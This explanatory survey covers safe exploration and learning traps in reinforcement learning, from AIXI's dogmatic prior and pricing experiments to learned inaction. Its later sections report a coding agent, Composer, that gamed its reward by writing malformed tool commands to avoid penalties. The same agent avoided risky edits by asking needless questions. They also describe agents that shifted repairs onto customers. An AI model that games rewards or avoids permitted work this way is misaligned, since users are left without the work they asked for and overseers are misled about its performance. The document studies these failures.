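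This objection is compatible with the theorem, because such an agent isn't asymptotically optimal. It will never eat the suspicious mushroom, even in the environment where the mushroom leads to Heaven. It is harder to explain how the agent became confident about things it has never tried. Diners can be confident about a dish they have never tried because they can rely on the kitchen, the food inspectors and previous customers.

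### How other theories avoid the problem

Most mathematical work on learning gives agents useful guarantees, so it must exclude Heaven or Hell. Plaut and colleagues group the assumptions that do this into three kinds: every error is recoverable, the agent knows in advance how to avoid the unrecoverable ones, or it can get outside help.

The most common assumption is that the agent can recover from any error. One version is that someone periodically resets the agent. Another is that the environment is ergodic (or "communicating"), so the agent can make up for any mistake by acting well for long enough.

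Both assumptions can be true in a laboratory or a simulator, but in other environments they can be far from true. Cohen and colleagues compare them with the assumption that measurement noise follows a bell curve. Real noise never follows one exactly, but algorithms that assume it does often fail only marginally. An algorithm that assumes it can always recover may fail catastrophically, because it disregards the possibility of catastrophe.

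A less obvious form is to measure regret from the state the agent has reached, and Plaut and colleagues also place asymptotic optimality in this group. Unlike resets and ergodicity, measuring regret this way is a scoring rule and places no conditions on the environment.

In a smaller body of work, the agent starts with some knowledge about safety. In some of these papers, it knows exactly which actions cause a catastrophe. In others, it knows one policy that is entirely safe, and someone periodically resets the agent. The first assumption suits a factory robot whose engineers can list the forbidden movements, but it is less helpful when nobody has a complete list.

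Baumann and colleagues examine how much recoverability is needed and conclude that an environment may contain bad regions as long as every state is *escapable*, meaning that the agent can leave it and get to where the best policy operates. This condition is weaker than requiring every policy to keep the agent out of dead ends.

The paper uses "ergodic" to describe rewards as well as environments. A reward process is ergodic if a single agent's average reward over a very long time equals the average over very many agents at one moment. The paper shows that, leaving aside agents that move in fixed cycles, this holds in the long run whenever a policy always leads to the same final set of states. Those can be states in which the agent has been destroyed. For example, if every delivery robot always takes the direct route through the crowd, every robot is eventually destroyed. Each robot's long-run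 average reward is then 0, and so is the fleet's, so the reward process is ergodic.

Even full recoverability doesn't guarantee that an agent stays able to act. In another example from Baumann and colleagues, an agent starts with 100 points and stakes some fraction of what it has on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails removes 40%. If the agent stakes everything every time, its expected total grows by 5% per toss and exceeds 13,000 after 100 tosses. A few extremely lucky runs account for this high average. A typical run has about 50 heads and 50 tails, and since one of each multiplies the total by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, the agent ends up with about half a point.

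No single toss is a trap, because the agent never reaches zero and could in principle always win everything back, though this becomes less and less likely. An agent that staked a quarter each time would typically finish with about 186 points. Baumann and colleagues report that an agent trained on this game with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, did better than one that staked everything but still finished with less than it started with. Training on a transformed score that reflects long-run growth fixed this, though researchers have so far applied such methods only to fairly simple tasks.

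### Exploring only where there is a way back

If the environment isn't ergodic, an agent can still try to explore only the part that is. It tries something new only if it is confident it can return, which is a practical version of the restaurant argument.

Moldovan and Abbeel made this precise in 2012. Suppose the agent starts in a home state and someone recalls it at a random time. Its exploration policy is *δ-safe* if some return policy would then get it home with probability at least δ, accounting for both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. If δ is 0.98, a learning helicopter has at least a 98% chance of landing safely when the experiment ends.

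Several simpler definitions of safety don't work. Knowing that a way back exists isn't enough. If one of two corridors leads home and the other ends in a drop, a robot that doesn't know which is which is in danger, even though it is certain that a safe route exists. Marking individual states as safe or unsafe isn't enough either, because a policy may be able to pass through a state once without much risk but not repeatedly. Planning with an average of the possible environments can also fail, because a route may look passable on average when no single return policy is reliable.

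Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that can be checked efficiently. Their algorithm plans with the average environment but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action will do. It first finds the best way home from every state, then looks for the most informative exploration that keeps the chance of getting home high enough. The stricter condition may reject some safe explorations, and in one of their examples it overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

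The experiment simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using height data from an orbiting camera. The rover could drive down steep slopes but not back up them. A rover using an ordinary exploration method, which favoured unfamiliar terrain and ignored safety, soon got stuck in a crater.

| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain after 15,000 steps |
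|---|---|
| None (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The cautious rover learned more than twice as much as the reckless one because it could keep moving. Accepting more risk let it learn much more still, but with a required level of 100% it couldn't explore at all. A rover that planned with the average terrain and no penalty did as badly as the reckless one, even at a required level of 98%.

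The 98% guarantee applies to each plan rather than the whole journey, because the algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the rover's current position as the new home. A rover that makes 15,000 plans could therefore accumulate considerable risk.

### Learning what cannot be undone

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover starts with detailed beliefs about the terrain. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn and colleagues try to learn from experience which steps are irreversible. They train a network to predict which of two events in recorded behaviour came first. The network can't do better than chance with an open door and a closed one, because either is about equally likely to come first, but it can learn that an intact vase always comes before a broken one. If one event reliably precedes another, whatever happened in between was probably irreversible. The training needs no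 human labels because the recordings already contain the order of events.

An agent can use these estimates to penalize steps that look irreversible while it explores, or to reject those steps when it acts. One of the test environments is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes around a warehouse but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

The method can treat an agent's habits as limits on what is possible. If a robot always goes from the kitchen to the hall and comes back by another route, the recordings may suggest that it can't return directly. Varied behaviour makes this error less likely. A more basic difficulty is that the network can't learn about broken vases until someone breaks one. An agent can't learn in this way that its own destruction is permanent, because its recordings stop there. It has to learn this from other agents, a simulator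 or a trainer who resets it.

In *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025), the agent keeps a running estimate of how often it gets back to a state within a few steps of taking each action, and receives a penalty for actions with a low estimate. The software also puts the agent back where it was if an action turns out much worse than expected. On a small grid with a cliff along one edge, falls dropped from 2.2 per episode to 0.004.

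When the parts were tested separately, the agent did slightly better with the undo alone than with the full system. With the reversibility penalty alone, it fell 2.4 times per episode, more often than an ordinary learner. A second task, in which a simulated taxi must pick up and drop off a passenger, showed the same pattern. So the benefit came entirely from the undo, which is available only where something can restore the environment to an earlier state.

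The agent also has to step off the cliff before the software can detect the mistake and undo it. The penalty for the undone move is then left out of the recorded score. Assigning no penalty to undone moves reproduces the published average scores on both tasks almost exactly. This is a useful way to learn in a simulator, but on a real cliff it would wrongly assume that a fall can be undone.

### Certifying the ground ahead

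In two 2026 papers, the agent is more cautious and enters a place only after establishing that it is safe. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, assume that safety doesn't change too abruptly from one place to the next. In their Mars simulation, a slope of more than 29 degrees is unsafe, and the gradient (the tangent of the slope angle) can change by at most 0.08 per cell. If the rover has established that a cell slopes at 24 degrees or less, the next cell can't exceed about 28 degrees, and the rover may enter it. The cell after that could reach 31 degrees, so the rover must measure again before going further. The rover also checks that it can reach each new cell from the certified area and return without leaving safe ground.

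If the assumptions hold, the rover stays on safe ground at every step of the run with a probability that the user chooses, such as 95%. Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee doesn't cover the whole run. The rover also ends up with a policy that is nearly optimal among policies that stay inside the safe area.

In the Mars test, the new algorithm never entered unsafe terrain, while an older method with similar guarantees entered it once. Murali and colleagues also report that the new algorithm certified nearly three times as many safe cells as the older one, 1,979 against 674. The larger figure can't be a plain count of cells, since the 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600.

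The guarantee holds only if the true terrain changes no faster than the assumed limit of 0.08. If the engineers choose a more cautious limit of 0.2, the rover in the example can't certify even the next cell, and it may never leave its starting area.

Murali and colleagues' rover also moves exactly as commanded, whereas real rovers skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) deals with movements that have random outcomes. It counts a state as completely safe only if the state is not itself dangerous, the robot can reach it without slipping into a worse one, and the robot can get back to its starting area despite the randomness. The paper also applies the method to pushing unfamiliar objects and demonstrates it on a real robot arm.

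These methods differ most in what somebody has to supply before the agent starts:

| Method | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Probabilities for the different ways the environment might work; an acceptable chance of not getting back |
| *There Is No Turning Back* | Varied recordings that include irreversible events; a cut-off for what counts as irreversible |
| Sorstkins and colleagues | A way to put the environment back by one step |
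| Murali and colleagues | Where every action leads; a safe starting area; a limit on how abruptly safety changes; the level at which danger begins |
| Shinde and colleagues | The odds of each outcome of every action; a starting area where the robot can always stay safe; a limit on abrupt changes; the level at which danger begins |

Some researchers are trying to reduce the number of assumptions. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), the agent learns how its actions affect its movement as it explores, and uses only policies that are safe under every possibility it hasn't yet ruled out. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) proves that an algorithm chooses only trajectories that stay safe and end in a reset, each with at least a chosen probability. But the first method still needs a safe place to start, because an agent can't find one by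 trial and error without taking the risk that the method is meant to avoid. Both papers' proofs also rely on other assumptions about the system.

### Undoing what software agents do

The same question comes up for language models that act through software tools, such as by editing files or sending emails. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between such an agent's context, which is the text it is working from, and the changes it has made in the world. One can always roll back the context by deleting the latest part of it, but changes in the world are harder to reverse. If the record of a sent email is deleted from the context, the recipient still has the email. The paper assigns each action a reversibility class so that people can work out from the available tools, before the agent begins, how much of a task they could later reverse.

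Many systems record what the agent does and, if something goes wrong, reverse the steps one by one. *POLAR* (2026) instead works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so that a person can inspect them before giving approval. This requires a formal description of the objects involved and their relationships, which someone again has to write in advance.

An undo command can also be less useful than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts tool actions into those that are exactly reversible, those that can only be compensated for, those that are difficult to recover from, and those that are irreversible. Experiments confirmed several of these labels but found exceptions, including one in Git, a program that programmers use to keep old versions of their files. The paper argues that operators can justify letting an agent act on its own only if they have a copy of the earlier state, permission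 to restore it, and a recovery procedure they have tested. They must also be sure that nothing irreversible has happened outside the system and that restoring the old state won't destroy later work. For example, if an agent damages a shared document in the morning and someone restores yesterday's version in the evening, other people lose everything they wrote in it during the day.

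## How beliefs can stop an agent from exploring

A Mars rover may never leave its starting area if its engineers assume too cautious a limit on the terrain. An agent without any safety rule can also fail to explore if it chooses the action that looks best and wrongly believes that the untried ones are worse.

### Prior, posterior and AIXI

A Bayesian agent's *prior* is the probability it gives each possible environment before observing anything. After each observation, the agent multiplies each environment's probability by how likely the observation was in that environment, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The revised probabilities are its *posterior*. If the observation was impossible in an environment, that environment's probability drops to zero permanently. If the observation was equally likely in two environments, the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change.

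A Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest expected value under its posterior. The policies it compares include plans such as "pull the lever once, and keep pulling it if it gives a reward", so the expected value includes the gain from learning. The agent explores when that gain exceeds the reward it gives up.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers all computable environments. In the usual version, an environment's weight is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it as a model of an ideal agent.

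Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, explains that this happens because a Bayes-optimal agent eventually decides that its current policy is good enough and that the expected payoff doesn't justify more exploration.

### An agent that stops on good evidence

Cohen and colleagues give an example with two levers. The safe lever always gives a reward of ½. The other lever either always gives 0, or gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step onwards. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to the second lever never working and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to its working from step i onwards, which is 1/4 for step 0 and 1/12 for step 1. The discount factor is 0.9.

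An agent that never tries the uncertain lever has a value of 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries the lever at step 0 and goes back to the safe one if the try fails. With probability 1/4 it then gets full reward forever, and otherwise it loses one step's reward, so its value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

So the agent explores early on. Now suppose that it tries the lever at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every environment in which the lever works by step 100. The probability of "never" rises to 102/103, which leaves 1/103 for all later starting times together. Another try is then worth at most

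102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.455.

This figure is generous because it counts full reward from now on in every environment where the lever ever works. It is still less than ½, so the agent pulls the safe lever. The safe lever pays ½ in all the remaining environments, so pulling it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, and the calculation comes out the same at every later step.

The same calculation shows that a failed try at step 8 or later permanently ends exploration. A more patient agent can keep exploring for longer, but it stops too. The threshold is step 98 with a discount factor of 0.99, and step 998 with 0.999.

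If the lever really does start working at step 1,000, an agent that has stopped exploring gets ½ per step forever when it could have had 1. It expects ½ and receives ½, so it never makes an error that could lead it to reconsider. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but not the value of actions it doesn't take. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the truth even in an environment that keeps changing, provided that the true environment is among those it considers. But an agent whose predictions are accurate can still be badly wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

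### The dogmatic prior

The agent with the levers started with a prior that gave the uncertain lever a reasonable chance of being good. Leike and Hutter show that a different prior, which they call the dogmatic prior, can keep AIXI from exploring at all. Such a prior can be built to make AIXI follow any computable policy, including "do nothing".

For example, a can-collecting robot might be in its charging dock, where its owner gives it a reward of 0.05 per step for being on standby. It could earn 0.6 per step by collecting cans. The construction starts from ξ, the average of all computable environments under an ordinary prior, and adds an imagined environment, ν. As long as the robot does nothing, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ. The first time the robot does anything else, the reward in ν drops to 0 permanently.

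The dogmatic prior mixes ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is small. If ε is 0.01, the robot is 99% sure that leaving the dock leads to Hell. The prior still gives every computable environment some probability, so it still meets the technical definition of open-mindedness.

Nothing the robot observes in the dock can change the 99%, even after a million steps, because everything it could observe there is equally likely under ν and ξ. It may learn a lot about cans by watching other robots leave their docks and bring them back, but those trips are just as likely under ν, where only the robot's *own* departure is fatal.

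The robot believes that leaving will earn a reward of 0 with probability 1/(1 + ε) and, at best, full reward with probability ε/(1 + ε). Leaving is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is always less than ε and is 0.0099 here. Doing nothing is worth 0.05, so the robot stays.

The theorem guarantees that the robot stays in its dock as long as the value of doing nothing, calculated with the ordinary mixture ξ, is above ε. If the owner stops rewarding standby and the robot's expected future reward from staying falls low enough, it may risk leaving because it would give up little by doing so. A smaller ε delays this. For any finite number of steps, some ε is small enough to keep the robot in its dock throughout, even if it never receives a reward, because ξ always assigns some probability to a future reward.

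Outside intervention works much faster. If someone overrides the robot's choice once and it receives any reward outside the dock, that reward immediately refutes ν, because it was impossible under ν.

Leike and Hutter accept that the dogmatic prior is unnatural, but it is hard to say why. AIXI's weights depend on program lengths, which depend on the programming language. A bad choice of language adds a limited number of errors if the agent only predicts, but the damage has no such limit if the agent acts. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic prior corresponds to a language in which programs from the ordinary language need only seven extra bits. Requiring a language that is easy to translate into and out of some standard one would still leave the standard language to be chosen. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to single out natural programming languages by how briefly each can simulate the others, and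 found that the ranking he was looking for doesn't exist.

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. This measure isn't neutral, because the score depends on which universal prior is used. If the prior is dogmatic about doing nothing, a policy that does nothing gets very nearly the highest possible score.

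The threat of Hell doesn't always stop an agent from exploring. An agent that cares only about the next reward ignores punishment that continues afterwards. A Bayes-optimal agent also becomes strongly asymptotically optimal if it considers only ergodic environments with a finite set of visible states and its effective horizon grows without limit. Leike contrasts this with environments from which the agent may not recover, where the prior can always be reweighted to make the agent dogmatic. The growing horizon is needed because an agent with a constant discount factor can give up on a good option even in an environment where it can recover from any mistake.

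### Sellers who never learn what customers would pay

Economists had studied this last possibility decades earlier. A shopkeeper who doesn't know what customers are willing to pay can learn by trying different prices, but each experiment may lose a sale. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, treated prices as the levers of a slot machine. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) report in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* that he showed optimal pricing does not, in general, guarantee that the seller eventually learns the true demand.

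*Experimentation and Competition* (Fishman and Rob, 1997) models a seller who doesn't know whether the market is strong or weak. For example, suppose every customer would pay 1, and 70% would pay 2 in a strong market but only 30% in a weak one. A price of 2 then brings in an average of 1.4 per customer in a strong market and 0.6 in a weak one. A price of 1 always brings in 1 per customer, because everyone buys in both kinds of market. For the same reason, the seller learns nothing by charging 1, so if that price is ever best, it is best forever.

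If the seller starts with a 50% belief that the market is strong and uses a discount factor of 0.9 per customer, the optimal policy is to charge 2 until refusals outnumber sales by two, and then charge 1 forever. In a strong market, the chance that refusals ever get one further ahead is 0.3/0.7, or 3/7, so the chance that they ever get two ahead is (3/7)², or about 18%. Those sellers lose 0.4 per customer from then on, even though they made the best decision at every step. Rothschild called this the "persistence of error", as Fishman and Rob note. They also find that competition makes the problem worse, because the more easily customers can compare prices, the less a firm gains from experimenting with high ones.

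Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that "incomplete learning", as he called it, can happen even when the seller may choose any price in a range. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller doesn't know which. At a price of 1, both formulas give 50%, so neither a sale nor a refusal helps the seller tell which is right. A seller who puts a probability of 2/3 on the second formula, and maximizes expected revenue from the next customer alone, will choose exactly 1. The result of each offer leaves the seller's belief unchanged, so the seller keeps choosing 1. The best price is about 0.78 under the first formula and 1.33 under the second, so the seller loses 6% to 8% of the attainable revenue forever.

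This can happen even if the seller doesn't start at 2/3. Harrison and colleagues prove that prices chosen in this short-sighted way can drift towards the uninformative price and settle there. They also give two modified policies that keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit, however many customers come. Such remedies are practical for a seller because a badly chosen price loses one sale but doesn't ruin the business.

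Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, prove that under general conditions a discounting agent's beliefs converge, though not always to the truth. In some problems, the optimal policy does lead to complete learning.

### The hot stove effect

People and organisations get stuck in a similar way without doing any Bayesian calculation. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. The paper shows that any learner that repeats what has worked becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones, so apparent timidity may just be a result of learning from experience.

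An agent can keep avoiding an option because it corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains that a learner who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the error, while a learner who underrates an option avoids it and doesn't discover the error. He extends the theory to learners who choose an underrated option less often rather than avoiding it entirely. Denrell has also applied the effect to discrimination and in-group bias, where people may keep a bad opinion of others because they rarely meet them.

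Suppose that an option wins 1 point with probability 60% and loses 1 point with probability 40%, while the alternative gives 0 points. A learner keeps choosing the option until its total falls below zero, then never chooses it again. Two out of three such learners eventually drop the option, even though it gains 0.2 points per try on average.

Learning more slowly makes the learner less likely to drop a good option. If it gives up only when it is 4 points down, the share of learners that drop the option falls to about 20%. But if the odds are reversed, so that the option is bad, the patient learner loses 4 points before giving up, while the hasty one loses only 1. Denrell and March find more generally that slow, imprecise or forgetful learners take more risks and try more new things, but also stay longer with bad options.

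### When learning is to blame

Only some of these failures are side effects of learning. The robot with the dogmatic prior would have refused to leave the dock at the first step, so learning didn't cause its failure but only failed to correct a bad prior. The agent with the two levers would have tried the uncertain lever at step 0 but refuses to after step 100 because of what it has learned. Learners who drop a good option after a bad start also do so because of what they have learned.

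The shopkeeper's case shows that the two causes can act together. The table gives, for three priors, the chance that an optimal seller in a strong market ends up charging the low price forever.

| Starting belief that the market is strong | Chance of getting stuck at the low price |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 15% | 100% |

At 50%, the seller gets stuck only after a run of bad luck. At 30%, a refusal from the first customer is enough to cause this. At 15%, the seller never tries the high price, so learning is not the cause.

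An agent can also be stuck while judging the odds correctly. If strong and weak markets are equally common, about 16% of the sellers who start at 50% and give up are in a strong market, which is exactly the probability each of them assigns to being in one. They know that they may be missing something and have correctly judged that finding out would cost too much. The hot-stove learners are worse off, because everyone who drops the good option has seen it lose more often than it wins and, if they take that experience at face value, believes it is bad.

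### When it is reasonable to stop

In the lever example, the agent stops exploring only to avoid losing one step's reward. The case for stopping is much stronger if the untried action might destroy the agent. Suppose that an agent receives a reward of ½ per step, and that an untried action leads to Heaven with probability p and to Hell with probability d. Otherwise, the action gives a reward of 0 once and changes nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the action is worth trying once only if p is greater than about 0.01 + 0.98d. For example, if the chance of Hell is 5%, the chance of Heaven must exceed about 6%.

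As the discount factor approaches 1, a wasted step stops mattering and the condition becomes p > d, so even a perfectly patient agent should leave the action alone if Hell is more likely than Heaven. An asymptotically optimal agent has to try the action anyway. Leike and Hutter note that extra exploration can cure AIXI of a bad prior, but that BayesExp, which explores this way, must take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

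As with the untried dish in the restaurant, the problem is the source of p and d. The robot in its dock calculates correctly, and it would be right to stay if ν were the true environment, but its 99% belief in Hell isn't based on anything that has happened. An onlooker who saw only its behaviour couldn't tell it from a prudent robot, and some designers deliberately make agents pessimistic for safety.

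## How rewards and punishments can teach an agent to do nothing

The robot in its charging dock does nothing because it started out with a bad prior. An agent can also *learn* to do nothing if its rewards make inaction the safest option. This learned inaction is a tendency to do nothing, refuse or defer when useful action is possible.

Suppose an assistant that repairs programs earns 1 point for a repair that works, loses 1 point for one that doesn't, and gets 0 if it makes no attempt. Attempting a repair is better than doing nothing only if it works more than half the time. If a failed repair loses 4 points instead, it must work more than 80% of the time. The assistant will make fewer attempts under the harsher penalty, and its designers may want that if a failed repair can delete someone's work.

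Doing nothing is harmful when it leaves a problem that the reward doesn't count. A customer who gets no repair still has a broken program, but the assistant gets the same score as if the program had been working. As with the hot stove effect, an assistant that has stopped attempting some kind of repair no longer finds out whether it could now succeed.

### Why a coding agent made fewer and fewer edits

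Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent called Composer, which reads files, runs commands and edits programs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026), the company's own account, explains how Cursor trains the agent on live use. It says Cursor uses real customers because a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well, but not the person using it.

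While customers use one version of the model, Cursor's software collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from their sessions and converts their reactions into rewards. Training then adjusts the model's weights, and Cursor releases the new version if tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so a customer may use several versions in one day. In a live comparison, this training made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in customers' programs and made customers 3.13% less likely to send dissatisfied replies.

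The training also taught Composer to avoid penalties without doing the work. Composer uses tools by writing commands in a set format, and Cursor originally left malformed commands out of the training data. Composer began to produce malformed commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) points out that the model doesn't need to know it is gaming the reward to do this.

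Training can encourage broken commands even when they are left out of the data, possibly because penalties for valid attempts make those attempts less likely. The probabilities of everything the model might write must add up to 1, so other outputs become more likely. Suppose that on a hard task the model makes a valid attempt nine times out of ten and otherwise writes a broken command. If a round of penalties halves the odds of a valid attempt, the share of broken commands rises from 10% to 18%, and a second round raises it to 31%. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken commands in the data as examples of failure.

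A subtler problem arose because part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask the customer a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues report that, because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask "never reverses", and that the editing rate falls steeply if nobody intervenes.

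They don't publish the reward function, so the table below uses invented rewards to show one quirk that would have this effect. Under rule A, a rejected edit scores −1, while an edit the customer keeps and a question both score 0. Under rule B, a kept edit scores 1, a rejected edit scores −1, and a question scores −0.2 because it takes up the customer's time.

| Chance that the customer keeps the edit | Rule A: edit | Rule A: question | Rule B: edit | Rule B: question |
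|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.01 | 0 | 0.98 | −0.2 |
| 80% | −0.20 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.2 |
| 50% | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 20% | −0.80 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.2 |

Under rule A, asking a question scores higher than making an edit in every row, even when the customer is almost certain to keep the edit. So as long as the agent makes any edits, it can raise its score by making fewer. Under rule B, asking scores higher only if the customer is less than 40% likely to keep the edit.

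If the score is an average per edit, an agent can raise it by avoiding risky edits, even when good edits are rewarded. An agent that makes all four edits in the table has an average success rate of 62%. If it asks a question instead of making the riskiest edit, its average rises to 76%. Dropping the next riskiest edit as well raises it to almost 90%, and an agent that makes only the safest edit reaches 99%.

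Frequent updates can make this drift fast. If each checkpoint made 3% fewer edits than the one before, the editing rate would fall to about 37% of its original level after a week of five-hour update cycles.

Jackson and colleagues caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users object to it, whereas a simulated benchmark records a higher score. The questions fit this argument poorly, because customers' reactions already affected the reward and Composer still drifted away from editing until the team noticed.

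The account comes from the company and includes no controlled comparison of the old and new reward functions. Still, it describes a commercial product in daily use, and the company had little reason to invent the failure. Nothing suggests that Composer had lost the ability to edit, so changing the reward was the right remedy if incentives were the cause.

### When good questions earn nothing

Composer asked too many questions, but training can also leave an agent asking questions that yield little information. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that need information from someone else, such as a patient describing symptoms, and are rewarded only for the final answer.

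Asking a good question helps such an agent only if it uses the reply. Suppose an agent gets 40% of diagnoses right from the opening description alone, and would get all of them right if it asked a good question and used the reply. If it asks a good question in a fraction q of cases and uses a fraction w of the replies, its success rate is 0.4 + 0.6qw. Going from no good questions to only good questions raises the success rate by 6 percentage points when w is 0.1, and by 54 points when w is 0.9. The formula is symmetrical in q and w, so learning to use replies also helps little if the agent rarely asks good questions. An agent that is bad at both therefore gets hardly any reward for improving at just one.

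Zou and colleagues call this information self-locking, and prove a more general version under several technical assumptions. When an agent is weak in both skills, its current ability to use replies limits how much one training update can improve its questions. Its current level in both skills limits how much the update can improve its use of replies. The agent therefore needs at least a certain number of updates to escape. The theorem shows that escape is slow but doesn't rule it out, so this isn't a trap in the sense used so far.

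The experiments trained two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with PPO, the algorithm from the coin-toss game. During ordinary training, rewards often rose while the information gained per question stayed flat or fell. To find out why, the team kept the sequences of questions fixed and used a better method to interpret the replies. The final reward then depended much more strongly on how informative the questions were. The questions did differ in value, but during training the agent used the replies too poorly for its rewards to reflect this.

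In another test, the agent had to diagnose a simulated patient who answered "Unknown" to everything. These answers lowered the agent's score from 41.25 to 30.5 before training, but only from 61 to 55.5 after training. Training had made the agent better at diagnosis but about half as dependent on what the patient told it. The agent also stuck to its first judgement more often.

The remedy, called AREW, gives each question in an episode a positive mark if it brings out new information and a negative mark if it doesn't. Training then shifts credit from the negative steps to the positive ones. If an episode contains two informative questions and four useless ones, each informative question gains half a unit of credit and each useless one loses a quarter, so the total doesn't change. The full version also marks whether each reply moved the agent's confidence towards the correct answer.

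The table gives some of the average scores out of 100. In the preference tasks, the agent must work out how much a user cares about each product feature by asking which of two products they prefer.

| Model and task | Before training | Ordinary training | Full AREW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferences (three features per question) | 10.0 | 18.3 | 80.3 |
| Qwen, medical diagnosis | 39.0 | 50.5 | 61.3 |
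| Qwen, troubleshooting (hard) | 13.3 | 21.3 | 42.3 |
| Llama, preferences (six features per question) | 5.7 | 6.0 | 54.7 |
| Llama, troubleshooting (easy) | 24.3 | 24.3 | 44.3 |

AREW, in its full version or with marks for questions only, beat ordinary training in all 28 comparisons, though once by just 0.4 points. The exact sizes of the gains are less certain. When the team reversed some of the marks at random on the first task in the table, the score fell from 80.3 to 40 with 10% of marks reversed, but was 65 with 20% reversed. With half reversed, the marks carry no information and should not help, yet the agent still scored 30.3, against 18.3 for ordinary training. Some of the differences between runs must therefore be due to chance. Chance might explain a gain of ten points, but not one of 60.

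A customer-service test produced behavior closer to Composer's deferral. The agent had to fix telephone faults, either with its own tools or by telling a simulated customer what to do. Under ordinary training, a larger Qwen model increasingly left repairs to the customer instead of using its own tools. It earned rewards when customers could fix the fault themselves, but still struggled with faults that required its tools. After 70 training steps, the average reward was 0.2 with ordinary training and 0.5 with AREW.

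### Agents that keep moving but get nowhere

In *The Agency Circuit*, Shahid (2026) studies a different failure, in which an agent seems to give up after repeated punishment. Shahid calls this "policy collapse", a term other researchers use for damage to the network itself. The agent moves around a 20-by-20 grid with a 5-by-5 "trap zone" in the middle. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for bumping into a wall. It also loses 0.01 points for an ordinary move and 0.1 for a move inside the trap zone, although the paper's map lists the trap-zone penalty as 2. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 500 steps.

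Two standard agents almost never reached the goal. One used DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The other added a curiosity bonus for events that the agent failed to predict. Curiosity doesn't help much here, because the penalties are always the same and soon stop being surprising.

Shahid's remedy is a separate network that uses the last 50 steps to predict how much punishment is coming, on a scale from 0 to 1. When this "helplessness" score exceeds 0.8, the circuit replaces the agent's move with a random one, but only inside the trap zone and only if it hasn't intervened in the last ten steps. An agent with this circuit reached the goal in most episodes.

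The standard agents stayed in the zone even though the rewards favored crossing it. Crossing takes about five moves and loses half a point, while staying for a whole episode loses 50 points. Unlike Composer, whose questions were a good response to a bad reward, these agents had a reasonable reward and responded badly to it. Shahid's explanation is that persistent penalties distort the agent's estimates until every action looks equally futile.

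The agents that the paper calls paralyzed were still moving, but in a loop of useless moves. Their only actions are up, down, left and right, so they can stand still only by pushing against a wall.

The circuit's main weakness is that someone has to tell it where the trap zone is. Designers who know the location could make the agent move at random there without measuring helplessness. Shahid didn't test such an agent, so it is unclear whether the extra network contributes anything. Shahid acknowledges that the circuit also needs a predefined list of moves and that the results come from a simple grid.

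The trained agent also succeeded in two new kinds of trap. In one, any action inside the zone sends the agent back to the start. The circuit's random moves happen only inside the zone, so they can't have helped. The agent must have succeeded by using the route it had already learned.

### The comparison with learned helplessness

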